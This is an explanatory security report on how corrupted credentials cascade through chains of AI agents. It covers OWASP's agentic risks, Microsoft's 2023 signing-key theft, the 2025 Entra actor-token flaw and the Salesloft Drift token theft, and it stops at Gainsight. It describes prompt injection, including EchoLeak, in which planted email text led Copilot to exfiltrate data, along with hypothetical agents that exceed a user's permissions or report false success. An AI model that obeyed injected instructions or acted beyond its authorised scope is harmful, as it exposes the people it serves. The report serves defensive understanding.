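# Cascading failures when AI agents act on corrupted identity credentials or cryptographic keys

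## Credentials, keys and chains of AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as sending mail, running code or calling other services. Nearly all of these actions involve somebody's system, which will refuse the agent unless it presents a credential. A credential is anything a party presents to prove its identity or its right to act, such as a password, API key, token or certificate. Agents also take messages from one another. Some check a message's cryptographic signature before acting on it, while others rely on the sender's display name.

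A stolen credential, or a name that points to the wrong party, lets an impostor pass as a trusted system. Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades. The newer risk is that an AI agent may act on the impostor's message within seconds, without a person reviewing it, and send the result to other agents that treat it as sound. A cascade is a failure in which one bad credential or decision causes others in systems that nobody initially attacked.

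### Who is this, and what may it do?

Authentication establishes who a party is, and authorisation determines what that party may do. A bank's app authenticates a customer by her password and fingerprint, then separately checks whether she may move money out of her employer's account. The system that does the checking is the verifier, and the set of actions that a credential permits is its scope. In practice the two checks often become one, because many credentials grant a right to something without identifying who is sending them. Neither check shows whether a message is true or whether the person at the other end wanted what it asks for, and much of the trouble with agents comes from systems that act as if it did.

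A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. Software computes the signature, a short string, from the secret key and the exact text of a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce one that does. Changing even a comma in the message makes the check fail. A successful check shows that some holder of the secret key signed exactly this text, but not who that holder was or whether someone is resending an old message (a replay).

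The verifier can get the public key from a certificate, a short file in which an authority that verifiers already trust states that the key belongs to a given name until a given date, and signs the statement. A browser connecting to a bank checks the authority's signature, the name and the dates, and then makes the bank's server prove that it holds the matching secret key. Certificates are public, so copying one doesn't help an impostor. But an impostor could persuade the authority to issue a certificate in someone else's name, or steal its signing key, which is the secret key an issuer uses to sign tokens or certificates. Anyone who holds the signing key can make tokens or certificates that verifiers accept.

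An API key is a much cruder credential, a long random string that a service gives to a customer. The customer's program sends the string with every request, and the service looks it up, finds the account and does what the request asks. Anyone who copies the string can make requests as that customer.

OAuth is a standard that spares people from giving one application their password for another. Someone who wants a scheduling assistant to read her calendar signs in on the calendar provider's own page and approves a list of permissions there. The provider then issues the assistant an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another on a user's or organisation's behalf, within that scope. Such a token often lasts about an hour, and many providers add a longer-lived one with which the application can fetch replacements without troubling the user. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens: they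 work for whoever holds them, with no proof that the holder is the party to whom the provider issued them. (A token can instead be tied to a secret key that its rightful holder keeps, so that a copy of the token alone is useless.)

Agents depend heavily on this last mechanism. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools, relies on OAuth for authorisation. But SANS, a security training organisation, points out that the protocol does not address how to store the resulting credentials, manage their lifetimes or set policy for them, which leaves that work to whoever builds the agent.

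### Booking a flight

Suppose a woman asks a travel assistant for a flight to Lisbon under 300 euros. The assistant is an orchestrator, the agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, and it has a search agent and a payment agent to call on. The example is invented, but the layout is a common one. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (a non-profit known for its lists of software risks), describes the same arrangement of specialist agents, messages between them and, optionally, one agent that coordinates. Identity comes up at six points:

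1. The woman logs in. The service checks her password and a code from her phone. This may well be the strongest check in the whole process.
2. The orchestrator starts work under a token in her name. From here on the software assumes that whatever reaches the orchestrator as her request came from her. Nothing repeats the login.
3. The orchestrator sends the search agent its part of the task. If both run inside one company, the search agent may accept the message simply because it arrived on the internal channel. If the search agent belongs to another firm, the orchestrator has found it through a published description, and assumes that the description and the agent behind it belong together.
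4. The search agent queries an airline with an API key. The airline checks the key and so learns which company is asking. It learns nothing about the woman. The search agent, for its part, assumes that the reply contains fares and only fares.
5. The orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay 280 euros to a named seller. The payment agent can check that the message came from the orchestrator. That the woman approved this seller and this amount it usually has to assume, unless the message carries a delegation token that records for whom the orchestrator is acting.
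6. The payment provider checks the payment agent's token and its scope, and charges the card.

A delegation chain is a sequence like this one, in which a person authorises an agent, that agent authorises another, and so on to the system that acts. Every check after the login covers only one hop. Yet each hop crosses a trust boundary and inherits the original authority, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System*. The specialists may also delegate further. By the time money moves, the only direct evidence of what the woman wanted is several messages back.

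Shared credentials also make it harder to tell from the logs which agent acted. If an agent uses a person's login, the airline's log shows the person, and if several agents share one service account, it shows only the account. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary, calls this an "attribution gap" and adds that without a distinct identity for the agent, nobody can limit its permissions to what it alone needs. Machine accounts, service identities and agents' API keys are called non-human identities, and OWASP warns that they may lack the session-by-session oversight that comes with human logins.

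### Four ways an identity goes bad

The simplest case is a stolen credential. For example, someone finds the search agent's API key in a log file and uses it to query the airline. The airline's check accepts the key, as it should, because the key is real. Only circumstances such as an unusual location or hour could reveal the theft.

An attacker can exploit an agent's credentials without breaking in to steal them. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a coding assistant with a powerful token for the code-hosting service GitHub. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent that should have far fewer rights. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent can then get it to publish or delete a private repository. PointGuard AI also notes that later sessions can misuse credentials that agents keep in memory.

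A forged credential is one that the proper issuer never issued. A forger who has stolen the signing key can make tokens that pass every cryptographic check. A forger without the key needs a flaw in verification, such as a verifier that reads the name in a token without checking the signature. Someone who steals a single token can impersonate one user, whereas a forger may be able to choose which user to impersonate. Cancelling individual tokens does not stop a forger who can make more, so the issuer has to replace the key or the verifier's owner has to fix the flaw.

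An identity can also be misbound, meaning that a name is attached to the wrong party. Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who registers a fake agent using a copy of a real agent's description. Other agents accept it as a peer and send it their coordination messages, which the attacker can then read or alter. No secret has leaked, and the fake agent may even sign its messages correctly with its own key. The error is in the register and precedes every later check. A bare display name is the extreme case because nothing binds it to anyone.

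Stale credentials are ones that have expired, or that the issuer has revoked, but that some verifier still accepts. Revoking a credential means declaring it invalid before it expires and getting every verifier to reject it. The second step is harder, because a verifier that checks tokens offline against a public key is not notified of the revocation. The holder of a stale credential may be honest. If an employee leaves the company at noon and her payment agent charges the company card at 12:30 under a token valid until 1:00, the payment is wrong even though nobody has impersonated anyone.

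These can overlap. A stolen key that its owner revoked last week and one forgotten server still accepts is both stolen and stale.

### How one failure leads to others

Cascades travel by two routes, and they call for different remedies.

A failure can spread when one credential leads to others. Suppose a thief steals the token that the travel assistant uses to read the woman's mail. The mailbox contains a message in which a colleague once sent her a key to the company's file storage. The storage holds a backup, which contains a database password. Each login is valid, and no step requires an AI agent, since a patient person or a short script could do the same. The token's scope, "read mail", is narrow, but its reach extends to the company's database. Reach means everything that the holder of a credential can read, change or trigger, including through other credentials found along the way.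 Whoever approved the mail permission would not have seen this reach on the screen.

The other route is a chain of decisions, each leading to the next. *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from the software security company Snyk, describes an invented case in which four agents run a firm's cloud servers. The planning agent queries a billing interface to find out how busy the servers are. Because of a unit error, services running at 30 to 80 per cent of capacity appear to be at 3 to 8 per cent. The agent stores the conclusion that they are badly underused and proposes shrinking them. An approval policy automatically accepts anything classed as a low-risk efficiency measure, so no person reads the plan. The deployment agent carries it out in several regions, and the security agent finds no rule against using fewer servers. The monitoring agent then reports success because alerts and costs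 have fallen.

Alerts have fallen because the overloaded services no longer receive the requests that would trigger them. The planning agent responds to the drop by looking for more services to shrink, and hours later customers' applications start timing out.

Every agent in that story is genuine and acts within its permissions. Snyk locates the fault in the handover, where the deployment agent treated delegation as authorisation and took the planner's authority to propose a change as proof that the change was correct. As a remedy, the lesson recommends that if agent A trusts B, A should not trust what C produces just because B trusts C.

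Revoking a key fixes nothing in this second kind of cascade. Snyk adds that restoring the servers would not fix it either, because the planning agent's memory would still record the shrinking as a success and the agent would propose it again. When a cascade spreads through credentials, by contrast, defenders have to find and replace every credential the intruder could have reached, which can be laborious but is a finite task.

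Snyk's example starts from a bug and involves no impostor, but a forged message from the billing interface with the wrong figures could have led the same four agents to take the same actions. Sotiropoulos describes a closer case, in which a detection agent raises a false alarm, either through its own error or because somebody injected the alert. The defence agents behind it treat the alarm as authoritative and start shutting down systems and isolating networks when there is no threat. One route can also lead to another, because a stolen token lets an attacker pose as a trusted agent, and an agent deceived this way may hand over another token.

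### Why a hijacked agent can hold a valid credential

A confused deputy is a party with legitimate authority that can be tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. In the version that OWASP describes, an agent has higher privileges than the user it serves. Suppose a user who is not allowed to see the salary table asks the agent to query it. The agent does so under its own database login, and the database correctly recognises the agent but does not check the user's permissions.

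Attackers often trick agents through prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because a language model takes in its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. An attacker can therefore leave the text in an email or a document for the agent to read later, without talking to the agent directly.

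EchoLeak was an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant that worked through email. In the variant Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker emails hidden instructions to someone in a company. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot uses the employee's permissions to send earlier messages and attachments outside the company. No password leaks, and the mail system has no basis for blocking access, because the employee is allowed to read all of the material and Copilot is allowed to act for the employee.

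As a standard defence, OWASP recommends giving agents the least privilege that the task allows and checking that the user who submits a prompt is authorised to perform the requested action. This is the right defence for the salary table, but in the EchoLeak case the user passes the check because the user is the victim. Narrower permissions would still have limited the loss, though perhaps by less than expected. OWASP also warns that agents can chain tools in unexpected ways, fetching sensitive data through one and exposing it through another, even when each tool enforces its own limits.

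Signatures do not solve this problem either. If the airline's reply in the travel example contained planted text that led the orchestrator to pick a fraudulent seller, the payment agent would still receive a properly signed order to pay. The signature would correctly show that the order came from the orchestrator.

### The place of these failures in OWASP's list

The nearest thing to a shared vocabulary for all this is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Each category carries a number with the prefix ASI, for the project's Agentic Security Initiative. Three of the ten bear directly on corrupted identities. In the release-candidate wording that Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, presented in January 2026, they come to this:

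| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | Weak scoping and loose delegation let agents gain rights or impersonate each other, through cached credentials, inherited roles or permissions that nobody meant to pass on |
| ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication | Agents exchange messages without encryption, authentication or a check on meaning, so that attackers can alter them, replay them or redirect the agents' goals |
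| ASI08, cascading failures | A single fault or malicious event spreads across linked agents, and their chained actions amplify the harm |

Unlike the other two categories, ASI08 classifies what a fault does after it has occurred. Snyk's lesson places a problem confined to one agent or one input under another heading, such as poisoned memory or spoofed messages, and uses ASI08 for the defect's spread across agents, sessions or domains. Adversa AI, another security vendor, likewise defines ASI08 by propagation. According to the trade publication SC Media, OWASP describes it as the amplification of an initial defect into system-wide impact, with symptoms that include rapid propagation and spread from one customer's systems to another's. A leaked airline key therefore falls under ASI03 and a message from a fake search agent under ASI07, and either incident also falls under ASI08 once other agents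 have passed the error on.

The list covers applications built from agents, but the identity systems beneath them are older and not specific to agents, so some credential failures fit it poorly. By the list's short definitions, a token forged with a stolen signing key does not clearly belong in any category, because the fault lies with the issuer, outside any agent. A chain of stolen passwords that never passes through an agent is not an ASI08 failure, however far it spreads.

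Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, that "these are not theoretical risks". They name an incident or exploit, such as EchoLeak, for six of the ten categories, but none for the other four, which include ASI03, ASI07 and ASI08.

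## Forged tokens: the Microsoft signing key theft of 2023 and the Entra flaw of 2025

In 2023 hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the mail of senior American officials. In 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that would have let him take over the accounts of almost any organisation on Microsoft's cloud. No AI agent took part in either case, but agents commonly present the same kind of signed token, and the systems that receive it would check it in the same way. That link is an inference from how such tokens work, since neither investigation looked at agents.

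### What a verifier can check in a token

When someone logs in, an identity provider (the issuer) creates a token, a short text containing the user's identifier, the issuer's name, the service the token is for (the audience) and an expiry time. The issuer signs the token with its signing key. The receiving service checks the signature using the matching public key, which it fetches from a list the issuer publishes. Microsoft (2023) explained in its technical analysis of the key theft that services trust any request whose signature passes this check.

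Besides the signature, a well-designed service checks whether this issuer, using this key, may vouch for this account, whether the token's audience is correct, and whether the token has expired. The programmers of each service have to make sure that some piece of code performs all these checks.

### An old consumer key that opened business mail

Microsoft runs one identity system for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and another for organisations, now called Entra ID and formerly Azure Active Directory. Each has its own signing keys, and a key from one should never work in the other. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intruders had signed their tokens with a consumer key that Microsoft created in 2016.

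Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021 but ran into difficulties while hardening the consumer system. Its staff replaced consumer keys by hand and infrequently, then stopped altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys. By 2023 it no longer signed anything with the 2016 key, but its services still accepted tokens signed with it.

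The stolen key should still have worked only for consumer mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also worked for business mail. In September 2018, the company began publishing information about its consumer and business keys in one shared list, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. The documentation specified which keys to accept for which accounts, but Microsoft's code library checked only the signature. When the mail system moved to the shared list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library did the complete check and added none of their own. From then on, the mail system would accept requests for business mail signed with a consumer key.

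If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, it would have been useless a year before the mail system acquired the flaw. The Board concluded that automatic replacement, or even an alert about ageing keys, would have left the key invalid by 2023. It also concluded that if the mail system had made the missing check, the intruders would not have reached any business or government mailbox.

### Who lost mail, and how much

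Microsoft called the intruders Storm-0558 at the time and had renamed them Antique Typhoon by August 2024. Several of the Board's sources tie them to the Chinese government. They had begun reading mail by mid-May 2023, and possibly earlier, since the usual logs went back only 30 days. A forged token let them open a mailbox in Outlook's web version as its owner, and a second flaw helped them stay there. According to Microsoft, they used the forged token to get an access token from the mail service, which would issue a new one to anyone who presented an old one. They could therefore keep getting tokens issued by Microsoft's own software.

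Microsoft first estimated that the theft affected about 25 organisations. The Board's final count was 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon, as well as four foreign government bodies and three think tanks. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

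These numbers are small compared with the access the key allowed. The Board found that the key and the flaw together gave full access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, anywhere in the world. Microsoft believes that the group chose few targets to lower the risk of detection. The same key could also have given access to other applications, including other companies' products, if they accepted consumer accounts or validated tokens carelessly. Microsoft was confident that this had not happened, but it released fixes to help customers improve token validation in their own applications (Microsoft, 2023).

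### How the State Department noticed

The State Department had bought an expensive licence that included a log of access to individual mail items, which few if any other victims had. Its security team had used this log to build an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the applications reading its mailboxes with the usual pattern. The team saw anomalies on 15 June 2023 and several alerts the next day. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. By 19 June they knew of six compromised accounts, some belonging to staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

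Microsoft initially assumed that the intruders had stolen genuine tokens from infected devices. On its advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected the same and spent two days collecting phones and other devices from victims, which did not help. According to Microsoft, the investigation changed when the intruders' sessions matched no token in its logs. Its analysts began to suspect a stolen business key, then found that the signatures came from a consumer key. No Microsoft system signs business tokens with a consumer key, so every such token had to be the group's, which made the search much easier.

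Other victims had much less evidence to work with. The Commerce Department learned of its intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June and could not examine its past records, because it lacked the premium licence under which Microsoft would have kept them. Some people mistook the warnings for spam. Congressman Bacon thought Microsoft's first email looked fraudulent, so he changed his password without using the link in it. Avoiding the link was sensible, but a new password does not stop an attacker who can sign tokens in the owner's name.

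### What nobody established about the theft

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, from an insider to a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. In September 2023 it published the explanation it considered most probable. In this account, the key ended up in a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program's memory, when the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021. Staff then moved the dump for debugging to a less protected network, where the intruders could have reached it through an engineer's account.

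Microsoft soon realised that it had no such dump. It told the Board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until 12 March 2024, as the Board was finishing its review. In the correction, Microsoft said it had not found a crash dump containing the key, but kept "operational errors" as its leading hypothesis.

Some circumstantial evidence supports a theft in 2021. Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August of that year, after compromising an engineer's device at a company that Microsoft then acquired. The group looked for documents about identity systems. But the Board found no direct evidence linking that intrusion to the key, and Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown whether they were connected. The Board also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

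With a copy of the key, the intruders could make tokens on their own machines without breaking into Microsoft's identity system, and Microsoft found no sign of a break-in there. Microsoft eventually replaced all the consumer keys that were active at the time and observed no further use of stolen keys. But an issuer that does not know how a key leaked cannot be sure that the next key is safe.

### The Entra flaw: a genuine token from the wrong customer

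Exploiting the 2025 flaw required no stolen signing key. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes how Microsoft's services impersonate users when they call one another. For example, when Exchange needs to look something up in a company's directory on behalf of an employee, it obtains an "actor token", signed by Entra ID, that authorizes it to act for other people. Exchange then places the actor token inside a second token, which names the employee and is unsigned.

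Whoever holds an actor token can therefore wrap it in a token that names any user, for 24 hours. Entra ID did not log the issuing of actor tokens, customers' access rules did not apply to them, and nobody could revoke them before they expired. Mollema thinks the design should never have existed. But each actor token was supposed to work only within one tenant, a customer's separate area in Entra ID.

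While preparing conference talks in July 2025, Mollema obtained an actor token in his own test tenant and put the identifier of a different tenant in the outer token. He sent it to Azure AD Graph, an older interface to Entra ID's directory, expecting a refusal. Instead, he got an error that the user did not exist in the other tenant, which meant the service had accepted the token and looked for the user. When he supplied the identifier of a real user there, the service returned data. Azure AD Graph had failed to check which tenant the actor token came from.

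An attacker could have impersonated a global administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant, and used that access to create accounts and reach the organisation's mail, files and cloud servers. The attack could also have spread between customers, because organisations often invite outsiders as guests, and a guest's record contains an identifier that an attacker could have used to enter the guest's home tenant. Mollema estimated that an attacker with a single actor token could have gathered, within minutes, enough information to compromise most of the world's tenants. He tried the individual steps only in his own tenants, so the speed remains an estimate.

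There is no evidence that anyone abused the flaw. Microsoft's advisory, *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), marks it as not exploited. MITRE's public record of the flaw, CVE-2025-55241, also titled *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), gives it the maximum severity score of 10. An assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to that record lists a proof of concept but no active attacks.

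The strength of the evidence that no one abused the flaw depends on whether an attacker would have changed a tenant or only read its directory. Changes usually left an audit entry that oddly paired an administrator's name with that of a Microsoft service, and Mollema published a search for this combination. Reading the directory left no trace in the customer's logs, so the finding that no one did so rests on Microsoft's internal telemetry. Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft deployed a fix three days later.

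### Which checks passed

In both cases every check that the services made came out correctly. The checks that would have exposed the intruder were missing.

| Check | Stolen key, 2023 | Faulty verifier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Passes, because the key is real | Passes on the inner token; the outer token has none |
| Issuer: may it vouch for this account? | Missing; would have failed, because a consumer key cannot vouch for a business account | Entra ID is the right issuer, but the service does not compare tenants; that comparison would have failed |
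| Audience | Passes, because the forger fills it in | Right service, wrong tenant; the service does not notice |
| Expiry | Passes, because the forger fills it in | Passes for 24 hours |
| Record of issue | Missing; would have failed | Inner token is genuine; Entra ID never issued the outer one |

The 2023 entries for audience and expiry are inferred from how tokens work, not taken from an investigator's finding. Someone who holds the signing key sets every field before signing, so even careful checks of those two fields cannot catch a forgery. In 2025, Mollema could not alter the actor token without breaking its signature, but he didn't need to, because the service read the user and tenant from the unsigned text around it.

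The two incidents therefore needed different remedies. After the 2023 theft, Microsoft had to replace the key, because fixing only the mail system would have left every consumer mailbox open. The 2025 flaw could only be fixed in the verifier. Replacing the key would not have helped, because Entra ID would have used the new key to sign the next actor token.

Better protection for keys would not have helped against the Entra flaw either. By September 2024, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company had responded to the 2023 theft by moving its signing keys into hardware modules and secured areas of Windows and automating their replacement. Ten months later, Mollema found that an attacker did not need a signing key.

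Microsoft's programme also covers the software that verifies tokens. The company reports that a single hardened library now validates 90 per cent of the Entra ID tokens for its own applications. This reduces the risk that one team will forget a necessary check, but an error in the shared library would affect nearly all token validation for those applications.

### Why a forged token looks normal downstream

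No test of the token alone can expose a forgery if the forger has the signing key and fills in every field plausibly. The service that accepts the forged token usually then starts a session or issues its own token, so the systems behind it receive only a valid credential in the victim's name. The logs also name the victim. Mollema writes that if an attacker had used the Entra flaw to change a tenant, a legitimate administrator would have appeared to have made the change, except to someone who knew the telltale log entry. Storm-0558 also sometimes connected through servers near its targets, so its location looked ordinary too.

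The evidence therefore has to come from somewhere else. In 2023, the State Department noticed unusual behaviour, and Microsoft noticed that it had no record of issuing the tokens. The Board recommends routinely checking tokens against issuance records. Google gives most credentials a unique number and records it in a database, so a forged token has no entry. However, the Board notes that an outside service that relies on a cloud provider for its logins cannot use this approach, which is a serious limit.

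The Board also recommends separate signing keys for each customer, so that a stolen key would affect only that customer. Issuers could also put private marks in their tokens that a forger might fail to copy, though the Board treats this only as an early warning. Another recommendation is to bind each token to a particular request or session. This works well against the theft of individual tokens, but someone with the signing key could probably forge a token bound to his own session. Binding would have helped in 2023 mainly by letting investigators rule out stolen tokens sooner.

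### A forged order in a chain of agents

Suppose a forger has the signing key of the login provider for the travel assistant described earlier. He makes a token in the woman's name and asks the orchestrator to pay 280 euros to a seller of his choice. The orchestrator checks the signature, which is valid, and sends the payment agent a signed instruction. The payment agent correctly confirms that the instruction came from the orchestrator. The payment provider then checks the payment agent's token, which is genuine, and charges the card.

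Only the first token is false, and the later signatures are genuine records of the steps that follow from it. A chain of agents will therefore carry out the forged order even if every agent checks signatures perfectly. A delegation token wouldn't help, because it would record the name of the woman being impersonated.

No investigator has described such an attack in these two cases, but the mail intrusion came close to its first two steps when the attackers used a forged token to get a genuine one from the mail service. The clean-up could be harder with agents. Microsoft had to cancel both the stolen key and the credentials derived from it, and it could do so because it owned the systems that held them. If the orchestrator and the payment agent belong to different companies, no single company can cancel everything. Storm-0558 only copied mail, but agents might have made payments or deleted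 files, and cancelling a token would not reverse either.

Detection may also be harder with agents. The State Department's alert worked because applications normally read its mailboxes in a regular pattern. An agent's reading varies more, because it depends on the current task, so a similar alert would probably miss more intrusions or raise more false alarms.

A more ordinary version of the Entra flaw could occur in a payment agent that serves several companies. Suppose one company's orchestrator sends the agent a properly signed instruction to pay from another company's account. If the agent checks only that the signature is valid, it will pay. The remedy is to compare the company in the credential with the company in the request at every hop, and to reject any user or account name that appears only in unsigned text.

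That comparison won't stop a forger who has the signing key, because he can make the names match. Asking the woman to confirm the payment on her phone might stop him, but only if the app she answers in doesn't accept logins from the same provider. Otherwise, he can forge a token for the app and confirm the payment himself.

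## Stolen access tokens of an AI chat agent: Salesloft Drift, 2025

In August 2025 intruders used tokens belonging to an AI chatbot called Drift to copy records from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. These were genuine bearer tokens, so they worked for the intruders just as they had for Drift. Unlike the attackers in the two Microsoft cases, the intruders needed neither a signing key nor a flaw in the verifier.

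### What the chatbot did and what it could open

Drift typically appeared as a small chat icon at the bottom right of a company's homepage (AJC, *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm*, 2025). Companies used it to turn conversations with visitors into sales leads in Salesforce (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesforce is an online service where companies keep records of their customers, deals and often support requests.

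The bot needs access to the company's Salesforce account to file leads at any hour, even when no employee is logged in. An administrator therefore connected the two once through OAuth, and Drift kept the resulting access tokens and the longer-lived refresh tokens. Drift's supplier, Salesloft, offered links to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*. Krebs on Security lists Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the services whose tokens the intruders stole.

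Salesloft, which bought Drift in February 2024, claims more than 5,000 customers across all its products. Drift ran one service for all its customers, so anyone who got far enough into that service could reach every customer's tokens. Each customer decided separately what to connect, and probably thought the decision involved only itself, Drift and Salesforce.

### How the intruders reached the tokens

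Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, and published the firm's findings in the *Trust Center*, the security page of the now combined Clari/Salesloft. Between March and June 2025 the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company kept its source code. They downloaded the contents of several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated jobs called workflows. They also copied secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

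Salesloft has not explained how the intruders first got into GitHub, or which secret they used to enter the AWS environment. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Google analyst Tyler McLellan said the group could use a single token stolen from Salesloft to get the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

Abrams (2025), in *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks*, reported a claim by the extortion group ShinyHunters that the thieves found the Drift tokens by searching Salesloft's source code with TruffleHog, a tool for finding secrets. Both this account and Mandiant's start in GitHub in March, but in Mandiant's the customers' tokens came from AWS. Mandiant's account is the better evidence because Mandiant could examine the systems. It was also unclear at the time whether ShinyHunters had taken part. Austin Larsen,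 another Google analyst, told Krebs on Security in September that he saw no compelling evidence that it had, and that the people boasting of the theft on Telegram seemed to know only what the press had reported.

### Ten days of copying, and a late warning

In the main timeline, published by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the thefts from Salesforce began on 8 August at the earliest and continued until at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The intruders, whom Google calls UNC6395, used a Python program to automate the copying for each organisation, and took records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and the thefts there stopped.

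Salesloft's first public notice mentioned a "security issue" and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security points out that the notice did not indicate that attackers had already stolen the tokens. Salesloft also told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them.

For eight days, Salesloft's wrong assurance that companies that had connected Drift only to their email did not need to act had stood uncorrected. On 28 August, Google's analysts confirmed that the intruders had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The analysts advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took the whole product offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, but Salesforce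 still had not reconnected it when IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) appeared in February.

Google counted "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" but did not confirm that data was stolen from all of them. The count stayed the same when the warning was extended to Drift's other connections. Salesforce said "a small number of customers" were affected. ShinyHunters is the only source for the figure of 1.5 billion stolen records.

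Companies could also have exposed the thieves by checking where Drift's requests came from. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of internet addresses. The thieves connected from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A company that accepted Drift's token only from the listed addresses would have rejected those logins. But the thieves had been inside Drift's own cloud environment and could perhaps have sent their requests from there, so the check might only have made them work harder.

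### The chatbot took no part

The thieves took Drift's tokens and used them from their own machines to get records from Salesforce. Nobody tricked Drift's language model, and its output did not help them. Neither Google nor Salesloft describes anyone sending the bot a deceptive message. The thieves could have retrieved the records even if the bot had been switched off for all ten days, so better defences against prompt injection would not have stopped them.

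In the logs, though, the activity appeared under the bot's account. Google's analysts told companies to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", the account that Drift used in Salesforce. An investigator who saw a strange export under that name might first have suspected that the chatbot had malfunctioned or been manipulated. The origin of the requests, rather than anything in the bot's behaviour, ruled this out.

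The AI product mattered because of the access companies had given it, which seems to have been broad. Cloudflare (2025), an internet security and content delivery provider, used the bot so that website visitors could contact the company. But the intruders could use the stolen credential to list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account and export the text of its support cases in bulk. That seems to be more access than the bot needed. Cloudflare now recommends least privilege for every outside application and no administrator accounts for suppliers.

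### Keys in the support tickets

Google's analysts judged that the group mainly wanted more credentials. It searched the stolen records for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, where companies store and analyse data. Support cases can contain such credentials because people who ask for help often paste in a log or a key to show what is going wrong. Some Cloudflare customers had sent secrets this way, although Cloudflare does not ask for them.

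According to Cloudflare's reconstruction, the intruders first logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and listed what was there. Over the next two days they counted accounts and users, studied how the support team handled cases and looked up the system's request limits. After nearly 48 hours of no activity, they returned on 16 August to count the cases. The next day they switched to a new IP address and exported all the cases in just over three minutes. Within half a minute they had deleted the export job to hide it, but other logs survived.

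Cloudflare learned of this when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, six days after the export. It then wrote its own tools to search the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced all of them and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

That number is a minimum for what leaked. Cloudflare searched for tokens it had issued itself, because those it could recognise and replace. If a ticket contained the password to a customer's own server, only the customer could change it, so Cloudflare urged customers to replace anything they had ever shared in a support case. Many of these people may never have heard of Drift. They had asked Cloudflare for help, Cloudflare had connected its support records to a chatbot, and the chatbot's supplier had lost the token. (Cloudflare also replaced the credentials for its own outside services, and now renews those connected to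 Salesforce every week.)

One entry in Cloudflare's timeline suggests that the thieves were trying out stolen keys while they were still copying data. On 9 August, three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the group tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer and found that it no longer worked. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from but thinks it may have come from another Drift customer. McLellan told CyberScoop that, as of late August, Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in any of its investigations.

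### Did the haul open Gainsight?

Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable the keys inside the stolen records. Cory Michal, head of security at the software company AppOmni, told IT Brew that those keys stay valid until each customer replaces them. Several later break-ins could therefore be a third step of the same cascade, and attackers have described them that way. The best documented is at Gainsight, a software company whose product also connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts.

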